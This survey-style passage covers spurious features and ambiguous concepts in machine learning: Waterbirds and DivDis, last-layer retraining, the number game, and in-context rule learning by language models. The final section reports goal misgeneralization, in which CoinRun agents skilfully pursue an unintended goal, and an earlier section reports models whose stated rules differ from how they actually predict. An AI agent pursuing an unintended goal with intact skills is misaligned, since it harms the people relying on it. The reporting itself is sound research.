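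Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show a landbird on land and 1,057 show a waterbird on water. The other 240 are mismatched: 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land. (Lee and colleagues give the same four counts but swap the two kinds of bird.) Background is therefore a spurious feature that gives the right answer for 95% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 until it made no errors on the training images. It then classified 97.3% of new images correctly when they had the same mix of birds and backgrounds, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations, called *worst-group accuracy*, was only 60.0%.

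The 240 mismatched images are disambiguating examples, because a classifier that goes only by background gets all of them wrong. Lee and colleagues removed them to make a harder version called Waterbirds-CC, for "complete correlation". (*AIM* (2025) uses a similar version called Waterbirds-100%.) A classifier that goes by the bird and one that goes by the background can now both have zero training error. After ordinary training on this version, worst-group accuracy was 7.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

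### Why networks tend to pick the background

Networks seem to learn the background first. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, average accuracy on new images was already 93.8%, but accuracy on training images in the worst group was only 7.1%. Training to the end raised that 7.1% to 100%. Much of this gain was probably memorisation, since the network still got 40% of new images in its worst group wrong.

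This tendency to rely on the simplest feature that works is called *simplicity bias*. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, gives the usual explanation. Training changes a network in proportion to its remaining errors, so once the network can classify an example correctly using an easy feature, that example does little to teach it another. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the standard training method has a bias of this kind in one simplified setting.

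MNIST-CIFAR, a task that Harshay Shah and colleagues designed in 2020, shows the bias in an extreme form. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a truck, so the digit and the vehicle predict the label equally well. To find out which one a network uses, researchers swap one and leave the other unchanged. Shah and colleagues found that their networks relied entirely on the digit. Larger networks, ensembles and several standard remedies made no difference. Yunis repeated the test with Muon, a newer training algorithm designed to make better use of weak features, and the network still did not use the vehicles.

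### Training two classifiers that differ

Lee and colleagues proposed a method called Diversify and Disambiguate, or DivDis, which trains several classifiers at once and then uses a few labels to choose one. It needs labelled *source* images, in which bird and background may always match, and unlabelled *target* images from the setting where people will use the classifier. It works as follows:

1. The network has one shared body and several output layers, or *heads*, each of which gives its own answer. Most of the experiments used two.
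2. Every head learns to predict the labels of the source images in the usual way.
3. At the same time, a penalty pushes the heads' answers on the target images towards statistical independence.
4. A smaller, optional penalty keeps each head's mix of answers on the target images close to an expected mix. Without it, a head could satisfy the independence penalty by calling every target image a landbird.
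5. After training, the program ranks the target images by how far apart the heads' predictions are. A person labels the images at the top of the list, and the program keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

The penalty in step 3 is the *mutual information* between two heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

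Here p(a, b) is the share of target images on which the first head answers a and the second answers b, and p(a) and p(b) are the corresponding shares for each head alone. The sum runs over all pairs of answers. In practice, the program uses the heads' predicted probabilities instead of counting their answers, so it can adjust the network gradually.

Suppose there are 100 target images, 25 for each combination of bird and background. If both heads classify by background, both predict "waterbird" on 50 images and "landbird" on the other 50. Each prediction then determines the other, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. If one head classifies by bird and the other by background, each of the four pairs of predictions occurs on 25 images. Every p(a, b) is then 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so the mutual information is zero.

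Rewarding the heads only for disagreeing would favour a head that always gives the opposite answer to the background head. This reversed head uses nothing except the background, yet it disagrees with the background head on all 100 images, while a bird head disagrees on only 50. The independence penalty discourages the reversed head as strongly as an exact copy, because the mutual information with the background head is 1 bit in both cases.

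Independence also helps rule out less obvious rivals. As with the coloured shapes, "waterbird or water background" and "waterbird and water background" fit all the matched images too. Together with the bird and background rules, they form six pairs, and only the bird and background rules are independent of each other on the 100 target images. The independence requirement therefore eliminates the two mixed rules before anyone labels a target image, and one label on any mismatched image decides between the remaining two. A real network can represent many more rules than these four, so this argument explains why the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

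### Four labels against 128

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two other ways of using extra labels on completely correlated data. One added labelled mismatched images to the training set. The other retrained the last layer of an ordinary network on a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with 4 labelled target images did better than either method did with 128.

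With 16 labels, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC. An ordinary ensemble of two separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. The labels helped little there because neither network had learned to classify images by the bird.

On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough to find the better head when the program chose which image to label, compared with about 32 labels when images were chosen at random. The better head was right on just over 75% of target images. The label settled which feature the classifier would use, but the classifier still made many mistakes recognising cars and trucks.

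In that task, people could even choose a head without labelling any target images. Lee and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that influenced each head's answer on a training image. Both heads gave the same answer, but the maps showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so anyone who knew the intended concept could pick the right head. This works when the rival features occupy different parts of the image. It would help much less with colour and shape, which occupy the same pixels.

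Lee and colleagues also proved how many labels on randomly chosen examples are enough to choose among N heads. If the best head's error rate is lower than the next best head's by Δ, then 2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ² labels keep the risk of a wrong choice below δ. With a 5% risk and a gap of 0.5, two heads require 36 labels and sixty-four heads require 63, so adding heads requires few extra labels.

The results were weaker on some other data. In a test on celebrity photographs, where the intended concept was wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training. In the chest-drain X-ray test, it raised overall accuracy from 88.3% to 93.4%, but the improvement was small for patients without a drain. For them, the area under the curve, the chance that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one,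 rose from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers also selected the unlabelled X-rays for this test so that half showed a drain, which they could do only because they already knew which X-rays showed one.

### Unlabelled images in which bird and background come apart

For Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues took their target images from the original validation set, which has 1,199 images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In that set, half of the birds of each kind have a land background and half have a water background, so bird type and background are independent, which is the relation that the DivDis penalty rewards. The four labels were used in addition to this unlabelled set, and the experiment doesn't show that four would be enough without it.

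In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, a similar method that, unlike DivDis, rewards disagreement. They varied how often the digit and the vehicle matched in MNIST-CIFAR's unlabelled images. DivDis did best when they matched in half the images. D-BAT did best when they never matched, because the digit rule and the vehicle rule then disagree on every image. With other mixes, each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. When the digit and the vehicle always matched, both methods did no better than guessing.

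Lee and colleagues' argument for independence holds for mixed target data but not for every target set. If every target image is mismatched, the bird rule is the exact reverse of the background rule, and the independence penalty pushes the heads away from the pair of rules people want. To choose between the penalties, someone has to know roughly how often the rival rules agree on the unlabelled images, which they can't learn from those images alone.

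Disagreement is also hard to train for. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) finds that some of the losses researchers use for this are inconsistent, meaning a classifier can minimize the loss without maximizing disagreement.

A similar condition applies to methods that look for the intended feature by comparing labelled data from several sources, or *environments*. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses a number γ to measure how differently the environments change the spurious feature. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may fail to identify the intended feature. In one setting, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

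### When no head has learned the intended feature

With labels, one can only choose among the heads that training has produced. To study this limit separately from the number of labels needed to choose, Benoit and colleagues always picked each method's best head, as if labels were unlimited. They also tried networks with different designs and different *pretraining*, meaning earlier training on other data. On Waterbirds-CC and a second image task, the second-best network scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. A network's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of how well it would do.

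With its second-best network, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% on Waterbirds-CC, even with the perfect chooser. More heads didn't help: accuracy was 51.7% with three, 49.6% with four and 48.4% with five, and performance fell further with many more, such as 64. D-BAT's worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1% from two heads to five.

Lee and colleagues had already found a milder form of the problem. In one of their tests, each image combined four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR photograph. In training, each of the four predicted the label perfectly. A network trained to use the photograph could reach 68.7% accuracy, but with four heads, the best head for the photograph reached only 53.4% (guessing would give 50%). The best head for the handwritten digit reached 99.4%. If people had meant the photograph, labels could not have selected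 a useful head, because none of the four did much better than guessing on that feature.

Benoit and colleagues also proved that making heads different isn't enough by itself. For example, if two target images both show waterbirds, three heads could label them "waterbird, landbird", "landbird, waterbird" and "landbird, landbird". No two heads agree on more than half of the images, and none is right on more than half. With 1,024 images, 2,047 heads can all differ this much and still do no better than guessing. In practice, two heads are often enough because networks learn some rules more easily than others, and the bird rule is among those they learn fairly easily.

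Different networks tend to learn different rules. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled data fixed and changed only the unlabelled images. The change lowered a plain network's score from 89.2% to 55.4% and raised a ResNet-18's from 56.7% to 77.0%.

Heads can also differ in ways unrelated to the rival concept people are worried about. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) uses these differences to find subgroups within a class. On Waterbirds, one of its classifiers picks out gulls standing upright, and another picks out compact diving birds, often in front of land.

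Yunis tried to bring out neglected features without any target images. After each training run, the method finds the three strongest directions in each of the network's weight matrices and prevents the next run from using them. On MNIST-CIFAR, early networks relied entirely on the digit. In later runs, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 70% of images, so those networks relied heavily on the vehicle. Error on ordinary test images also rose, because vehicles are harder to recognise.

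The method was no better than an ordinary ensemble on larger image networks. A different technique, which rewards networks for representing images differently from one another, did help there. Neither it nor several alternatives beat ordinary ensembles in language modelling.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that has learned both bird and background but relies too much on the background may need only a small repair. *Last-layer retraining* keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new final layer on labelled images held back from the original training. In the best-known version, deep feature reweighting, these images include equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background, so background no longer predicts the label. Deep feature reweighting was the method that needed more than 128 labels to match DivDis with 4. A likely reason is that Waterbirds-CC has no mismatched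 training images from which the network could learn to recognise the bird.

Later work found, surprisingly, that retraining could help even when the held-out images were a random sample of the unbalanced training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for the reason. Their measurements didn't support their first hypothesis, which was that ordinary training squeezes all the images of a class together in the network's internal representation and that fresh images reverse this.

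They then varied the balance of the training set and the held-out set separately, keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Some earlier successful methods had balanced the held-out data indirectly. One gives more weight to held-out images that the original network gets wrong, and in Waterbirds many of those are mismatched. This method still needs some mismatched images, though it doesn't need background labels.

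Making a balanced set requires checking many more images than the set contains. If researchers hold back a fifth of the Waterbirds training images, they have 959, of which about 11 show a waterbird on land. A balanced set can then have only about 44 images, but someone has to check both bird and background in all 959. The standard labels also contain some mistakes, as Hill and colleagues note, and a few among those 11 images would matter a lot.

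*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports success with even fewer images. Directly editing a trained network with ten cleaned-up samples substantially reduced its reliance on backgrounds. As with a balanced set, people have to know that the background is the problem before they can prepare the samples.

### Letting a pretrained network choose the images

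People don't always know which spurious feature to look for, so Tamkin and colleagues tested whether a network's confidence could identify the informative images. They took a network from BiT, a family of image networks pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it on 40 labelled images from the original version of Waterbirds. They then added labels for the five images on which the network was least confident, retrained it, and repeated this until they had added 320 labels. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with randomly chosen images.

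They did the same for three other tasks with their own starting sets and label budgets, using a pretrained language model for the text task. The last column shows how many times fewer labels active querying needed to match the final accuracy of random labelling:

| Dataset | Task | Gain in accuracy | Reduction in labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 11 points | 5 times |
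| iWildCam | Species in wildlife-camera photographs | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| Treeperson | Whether a photograph contains a person | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Amazon | Star rating from the text of a review | 1 point | 1.3 times |

On Waterbirds, most of the gain came from mismatched images, where accuracy rose by 25 points. A random sample of 320 images contains about 16 mismatched ones, of which only about 4 show a waterbird on land. The pretrained network selected far more mismatched images, including more waterbirds on land, although it had no information that backgrounds mattered. When Tamkin and colleagues made mismatched images more common, the advantage over random labelling shrank, which is consistent with the gain coming from finding those images.

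Without pretraining, active querying gave no benefit or made results worse. These networks selected too many images with water backgrounds, whether or not the bird matched the background. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes bird and background *linearly separable*, meaning a weighted sum of the network's internal values can tell them apart. A network can then be uncertain about an image because its bird and background indicate different labels.

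To test this, they trained linear classifiers to identify all four combinations from the networks' internal values. Accuracy was 40% with pretraining and 31% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference was much larger for waterbirds on land (63% against 19%). This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since pretraining changes many other things about a network. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also relies on linear structure, in models trained on both images and text, to obtain representations that don't depend on the background.

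The fivefold saving doesn't count the labels used in pretraining. ImageNet has millions of labelled images, many of them of birds, so the network had already learned a lot about birds before active querying began. The benefit also depended on how similar the new task was to the pretraining data. On microscope images of tumours and on satellite photographs, active querying did no better than labelling images chosen at random, and sometimes did worse, even with a pretrained network.

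Querying also can't find images that aren't in the unlabelled pool. The Waterbirds-CC training images include no mismatched ones, so querying them would have found none.

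## Number rules and attribute rules learned from a few examples

Most of the remedies so far depend on finding an input that a rival concept gets wrong. People can often settle on the intended concept without such an input. Suppose a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and people are told only that it accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most conclude that it accepts powers of two. "Even numbers" fits the four examples equally well, and more examples of accepted numbers can't remove it from the version space, because every power of two is even.

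Psychologists call this task the *number game*. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Joshua Tenenbaum argued that people's answers follow from Bayes' rule and an assumption about where the examples come from.

### The size principle

If the rule were "even numbers" and the program picked its examples at random from the numbers it accepts, four powers of two would be a surprising coincidence. Bayes' rule measures how surprising. For a candidate rule h and a set of examples X,

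P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) / P(X).

P(h) is the *prior*, the probability of the rule before anyone sees an example. P(X | h) is the *likelihood*, the probability of getting these examples if the rule is right. Suppose the rule accepts |h| numbers and the program draws n examples independently, each equally likely to be any of those numbers. The likelihood is then 1/|h|ⁿ if the rule accepts all the examples, and zero if it doesn't.

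Between 1 and 100 there are 50 even numbers and six powers of two, leaving out 1. If examples are drawn at random from the intended concept, each one that fits both rules multiplies the odds in favour of "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8.3. Four such examples multiply the odds by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller rules the *size principle*. Someone who began by thinking "even numbers" a hundred times more likely would favour "powers of two" after the third example.

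The size principle isn't enough on its own, because the smallest rule that fits is always the list of examples itself. It favors "only 2, 8, 16 and 64" over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People ignore the list because they give such an arbitrary rule a tiny prior probability. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four numbers from 100, so if all those lists together were as plausible as "powers of two", each would start out almost four million times less likely.

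### Where the examples come from

The factor of 4,800 depends on the program drawing its examples from the numbers it accepts, which psychologists call *strong sampling*. Under *weak sampling*, someone picks numbers without regard to the rule and then finds out whether the program accepts them. If the picks are 16, 8, 2 and 64, the program would accept all four under either rule. The chance of picking those numbers doesn't depend on the rule either, so the likelihoods are equal and the examples give no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

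Weak sampling has the advantage of also producing rejections. If the rule is "powers of two", the program rejects the other 44 even numbers, and any one of these rejections would rule out "even numbers". Four random picks include at least one of those 44 numbers 90% of the time.

A learner that wrongly assumes strong sampling can learn the wrong concept. Suppose every photograph labelled "waterbird" shows a bird on water because of where the photographer was standing. Under the size principle, the absence of any other background is strong evidence that "waterbird" means "waterbird on water", and each new photograph strengthens that evidence. This inference is valid if the photographs are a random sample of everything people call a waterbird, but collections of photographs are seldom random samples.

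People seem to take account of how someone chose the examples, although the effect is smaller than it first appeared. In 2007, Fei Xu and Tenenbaum showed adults three examples of a made-up word, all from the same narrow category. Either a teacher who knew the word picked the examples, or the learners guessed two of them and learned that they were right. Learners gave the word a narrower meaning when the teacher had picked. The effect size was 1.49 standard deviations, but that estimate came from 14 people and was very uncertain. Lewis and Frank ran five replications in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016). The first, with 195 people after exclusions, found an effect of only 0.17, which could easily have been chance. Across all five, the effect was in the same direction but smaller than in the original.

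### How people and language models play the number game

In Tenenbaum's experiment, eight people saw one or four numbers that a program accepted, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they rated multiples of ten near 1 and everything else near 0, although the rule "multiples of five" also fits those four numbers.

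People were much less sure with only one example. Given only the number 16, they rated most numbers about equally, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. When they saw four examples that follow no simple rule, such as 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers close to the examples. Their ratings fell below one half about two or three numbers beyond the smallest and largest examples.

Tenenbaum's model reproduces these patterns. Its 5,083 candidate rules consist of 33 mathematical rules, such as "odd numbers" or "multiples of seven", and every interval of consecutive numbers. Each group gets half of the prior probability. To predict the rating for a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the rules that accept it. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly all the probability belongs to one rule, so the ratings are close to 0 or 1. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the shortest interval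 that fits has 8 numbers, and the interval from 15 to 24 has 10. Four examples favour the shorter one by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1, so many intervals remain plausible and the ratings fall off gradually.

The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. This fell to 74% without the size principle, and to 47% in a version that always chose the single smallest rule. Eight people is a very small sample, but by the model's logic, a few examples should be enough only if the smallest plausible rule is much smaller than the next one. In a related task where the candidates were overlapping rectangles, Tenenbaum found that people needed about 50 examples to settle on the smallest one.

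Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each of 255 sets of one to four examples that people had already judged, they asked the model about every number from 1 to 100. With a single example, o1-mini accepted little besides that number. With four examples, its answers matched the Bayesian model's about as closely as people's did. The other models they tried, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B, generalised less and showed no such clear pattern.

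Bazigaran and Sohn also tested which parts of the Bayesian model mattered. Of the versions tested, the one with no prior that used only the rule with the highest likelihood matched o1-mini best and people worst. People also use a sense of which rules are worth considering, beyond what the examples show. Without a prior, the best explanation of a single 16 is "only 16", which fits the one-example result.

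Tenenbaum chose the mathematical rules in that list by hand. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system that uses one language model to propose rules in English and translate them into programs. A smaller language model supplies the prior, based on the probability it assigns to each rule's wording.

### Averaging a few examples into a prototype

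Candidate rules are much harder to write down for photographs. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, explain learning from a few photographs without listing them. An image network turns each picture into a point in a 2,048-dimensional space. As with the digits, they average each class's labelled points into a prototype, then assign a new picture to the class whose prototype is nearer.

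One study trained a ResNet-50 on 1,000 categories of photograph, then tested it on pairs from 1,000 new categories, such as coatis and numbats. With one labelled picture of each category in a pair, its accuracy was 92.0% on average, and with five it was 98.6%. An untrained network given five pictures of each reached only 56%, so the few labels worked because of what the trained network had already learned. Networks trained without category labels also did well, so that earlier learning didn't have to come from labelled pictures.

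Sorscher and colleagues predict the error from the shape of the two classes. If each class has m labelled examples, the error on new pictures from class a is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio, whose main terms are

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(Dm) + V_b/m + V_a).

- R_a and R_b are the radii of the two classes, meaning how far their pictures typically lie from the centre of the class.
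- S is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a².
- D is the dimension of class a, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its pictures vary.
- V_a and V_b measure how much each class varies along the line that joins the two centres.

If the classes have equal radii and don't vary along that line, the formula reduces to ½S√(Dm). When S is 0.5 and there is one example per class, a dimension of 9 gives a ratio of 0.75 and an error of 23%, while a dimension of 36 gives a ratio of 1.5 and an error of 7%. Four examples per class with a dimension of 9 also give an error of 7%, so in this simple case quadrupling the dimension helps as much as quadrupling the number of labels.

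Variation in more directions makes a class easier to learn from a few examples. A single example always differs from the centre of its class in ways that don't matter, such as the animal's pose. If there are only a few such ways, a new picture may share them with the wrong prototype. If there are many independent ones, the chance resemblances mostly cancel out. This advantage is specific to learning from few examples. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) point out in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that a network can keep more familiar classes apart if each has a low dimension.

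The term with the two radii matters most with one example, and it can make a classifier worse than guessing. A single picture from a varied class tends to lie far from the class's centre, so other pictures from that class may be closer to the prototype of a more compact class. For one pair of flowers, one-shot learning recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos. More labels shrink this bias but not V_a, so some errors can remain even with unlimited examples.

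The formula also worked on recordings from the visual cortex of macaques, where five examples per object gave 84% accuracy on average. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* extends the test to human brain activity, using about a million pairs of concepts and a network that predicts how the brain responds to each picture. Errors were less common when the two concepts differed more in meaning.

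A category's name can replace the labelled pictures. Sorscher and colleagues took numerical representations of words from a model trained only on text, and used the 1,000 familiar categories to align them with the image network's space. They could then make a prototype for a new category from its name, without any pictures. Accuracy was 93.4%, slightly better than with one labelled picture.

None of these tests deliberately included a rival concept, like the background in Waterbirds, and averaging examples doesn't determine which concept is intended. If the only waterbird example is on water and the only landbird example is on land, the two prototypes differ in both bird and background. A new waterbird on land will be assigned to the class with the closer prototype, which depends on how strongly the network represents each feature. Examples on varied backgrounds would help because the backgrounds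 would cancel out in the average.

Prototypes also need a space in which members of a class lie close together. On the ordinary number line, the average of 16, 8, 2 and 64 is 22.5, and the nearest whole numbers, 22 and 23, are not powers of two. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies the same formula to rules about relations in images by treating all the examples of a rule as one cloud of points. This can work if the network represents the rule's examples as a separate cloud.

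### Enough examples to identify a rule

Language models can learn a task from labelled examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. When a model gets a rule wrong, the examples may have been ambiguous or the model may have failed to use them. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) separates these explanations by listing every rule that fits the examples.

Each item in the experiment has seven or eight attributes, and each attribute is low, medium or high. A hidden rule determines whether an action helps or hurts the item. The rule has three or four conditions, such as "attribute 1 is at least medium", and the other attributes are irrelevant. An AND rule requires all its conditions, an OR rule requires at least one, and a threshold rule requires two out of three or three out of four. The model is given the rule's form but not the number of conditions. The prompt contains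 100 or 200 labelled items, half "help" and half "hurt".

Liu and colleagues made 48 rules and checked each one against all rivals of the same form. With 100 examples, 47 of the 48 were the only rule left. The exception had one remaining rival, and with 200 examples every rule was the only one left. In most cases, far fewer examples would have been enough:

| Rule | Median examples needed | Rivals left after 5 | After 12 | After 30 |
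|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, 3 conditions | 14–16 | 1,013 | 24 | 0 |
| AND, 4 conditions | 15–17 | 2,091 | 88 | 0 |
| 2 out of 3 | 25 | 9,881 | 251 | 0 |
| 3 out of 4 | 26–32 | 41,537 | 660 | 4 |
| OR, 3 conditions | 16–24 | 82 | 2 | 0 |
| OR, 4 conditions | 31–52 | 95 | 3 | 1 |

The numbers of rivals are also medians. For AND rules with three conditions, the result is close to the 14 yes/no answers needed to tell all the possible rules apart. There are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible rules, because each of the seven attributes can be unrestricted or have one of three restrictions.

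Examples quickly rule out most rivals to an OR rule, but ruling out the last few can take many more. A rival that leaves out one of four conditions differs from the true rule only on items that meet that condition and none of the other three, and such items can be rare. When Liu and colleagues drew new sets of examples for the same rules, between 72% and 96% of the variation in the number of examples needed came from which ones they happened to draw, more than came from the choice of rule.

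Answering a question about one new item usually takes fewer examples, because the remaining rules may all agree on it. For an ideal reasoner that keeps track of every possible rule, the median was between 7 and 21 examples, depending on the kind of rule and the set of examples. With 100 examples, it could answer all but one of the 1,536 test questions with certainty.

### Good predictions and bad rules

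Liu and colleagues tested four models with public weights: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. All four are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. For each rule, Liu and colleagues had each model classify 32 new items directly and, in a separate prompt, state the rule. They then checked how well the stated rule classified the same kinds of items.

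Direct predictions were right 67% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stated rules were right only 50% to 63% of the time. A model's stated rule gave the wrong answer for 32% to 39% of the items that the model had classified correctly. The opposite happened less often. For Qwen, the stated rule was wrong on 84 items that the model had classified correctly and right on 18 that it had misclassified.

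The stated rules were usually too long. No model ever named exactly the right set of attributes. On average, the models listed between 6.6 and 7.5 attributes, nearly all of them, although at most four mattered. The prompt told the models to list only the features that matter and to change an initially empty rule as little as possible, so the instructions can't easily explain the long lists.

The harm from a needless attribute depends on the form of the rule. In an AND rule, the attribute has no effect if the model allows all three of its levels. In an OR rule, allowing all three makes every item count as "help", and accuracy drops to 50%. The models often allowed too many levels in OR rules, and their stated OR rules scored 50% or 51%.

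Hints helped only when they revealed most of the answer. When Liu and colleagues named the relevant attributes, the models recovered between 19% and 84% of the AND rules but none of the others. When they also supplied the correct levels, recovery rose to at least 97% for AND rules and 81% for OR rules, but the prompt then contained the whole rule, so the models only had to copy it. Adding one wrong level to each attribute in the hint reduced recovery of OR rules to between 0% and 38%, although the labelled examples were enough to show the mistake. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to criticise and revise their rule, didn't reliably help.

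Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,000 threshold rules, each with its own 100 or 200 examples. On new threshold rules, its accuracy at stating the rule rose from 0% to 96%, but the accuracy of its direct predictions fell from 64% to 50%, no better than guessing. Training on both tasks together brought accuracy to 97% for stating rules and 98% for predictions. The jointly trained model did about as well on AND and OR rules, which were not in its training data.

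The improved model can find a new rule from only the examples in its prompt, but it learned to do this by training on at least 300,000 labelled items. A program generated those labels with almost no effort, because the researchers already knew the rules. The training also biased the model toward certain kinds of rule. An AND rule requires all of the conditions and an OR rule requires at least one, so both are closely related to threshold rules. The results therefore don't show whether the model could learn very different concepts from a few examples.

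### Whether a model uses the rule it states

A model that states a bad rule may still be using the right one without being able to put it into words, or it may predict without any rule, for instance by comparing a new item with similar examples. Liu and colleagues leave open how the stated rules relate to the computation behind the predictions, but their paired comparison makes it unlikely that the models predicted by applying those rules.

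The models' predictions show that they hadn't fully learned the right rule in any form, because following it would have given nearly perfect scores. Even a perfect score on 32 questions would leave some doubt, because a different rule that disagrees with the intended one on only 1% of items would usually score perfectly too.

The fine-tuned model showed the opposite pattern when trained only on stating rules. It stated almost all of them correctly but predicted no better than chance. It may have lost the ability to answer one-word questions, but either way, stating a rule correctly didn't guarantee predicting correctly. Training on both tasks made the statements and predictions agree, although that doesn't prove that one produces the other.

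A person who tries to save labels by asking a model what it has learned may be misled, because the model may not classify items by the rule it states. If the stated rule is wrong, correcting it may not change the model's predictions, and if it is right, the person may stop labelling too soon. The statement is still useful as a source of rival concepts to test. A person can find items on which the stated rule and the intended rule disagree and see how the model classifies them. In this experiment, researchers could ask about every possible item, since seven attributes with three levels each allow only 2,187. The answers would show which rule, if any, the model follows in practice.

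## Goals of game agents and household robots that training leaves open

A program that acts can also learn the wrong concept, which in this case is a goal. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The rewards serve as labels. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the agent may learn either one.

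The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. "Get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" require the same moves on every level like this, so they are rival concepts.

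Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*: the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. They think it could be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an incompetent agent can do harm only by accident.

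An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In a later paper about the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50% for picking up coins in passing. The difference is weak evidence that the agent partly grasped the goal, because it may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

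### What a few unusual levels changed

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. When that share was 2%, agents ran past the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares helped more.

These levels resemble disambiguating examples. If the coin lies halfway along on a high ledge, an agent that runs underneath misses the reward that an agent going for the coin would get. But a random position can also put the coin directly in the agent's path, where both would collect it. Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, and if running to the end collects the coin in about 55% of them, only about 900 separate the two goals.

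These rewards are only partly comparable to labels. The game computed them without anyone labeling the levels, and it could do so for any number of levels. A reward also gives less guidance than a label, because it depends on what the agent did and doesn't show what the agent should have done. An agent that never touches a coin in the middle of a level never learns that such coins earn a reward. Agents also play the same levels repeatedly. Training lasted 200 million time steps and one play lasts at most 1,000, so the agent played at least 200,000 times. About 4,000 or more of those plays were on the unusual levels, which is only 2% of the training data but would be a lot of labels.

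As with the mismatched birds, the researchers had to know what to vary. The 100,000 levels already differed in layout, but that didn't prevent the failure.

How much variation is enough depends on the game. In a replication of the CoinRun experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins evenly over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to handle coins anywhere. In a maze where a mouse has to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within an area in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the area. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

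Agents can also learn rival goals that few people would think to list. The CoinRun agent has two parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running through the wall all 114 times. The actor had apparently learned to go right, and the critic to get to the wall.

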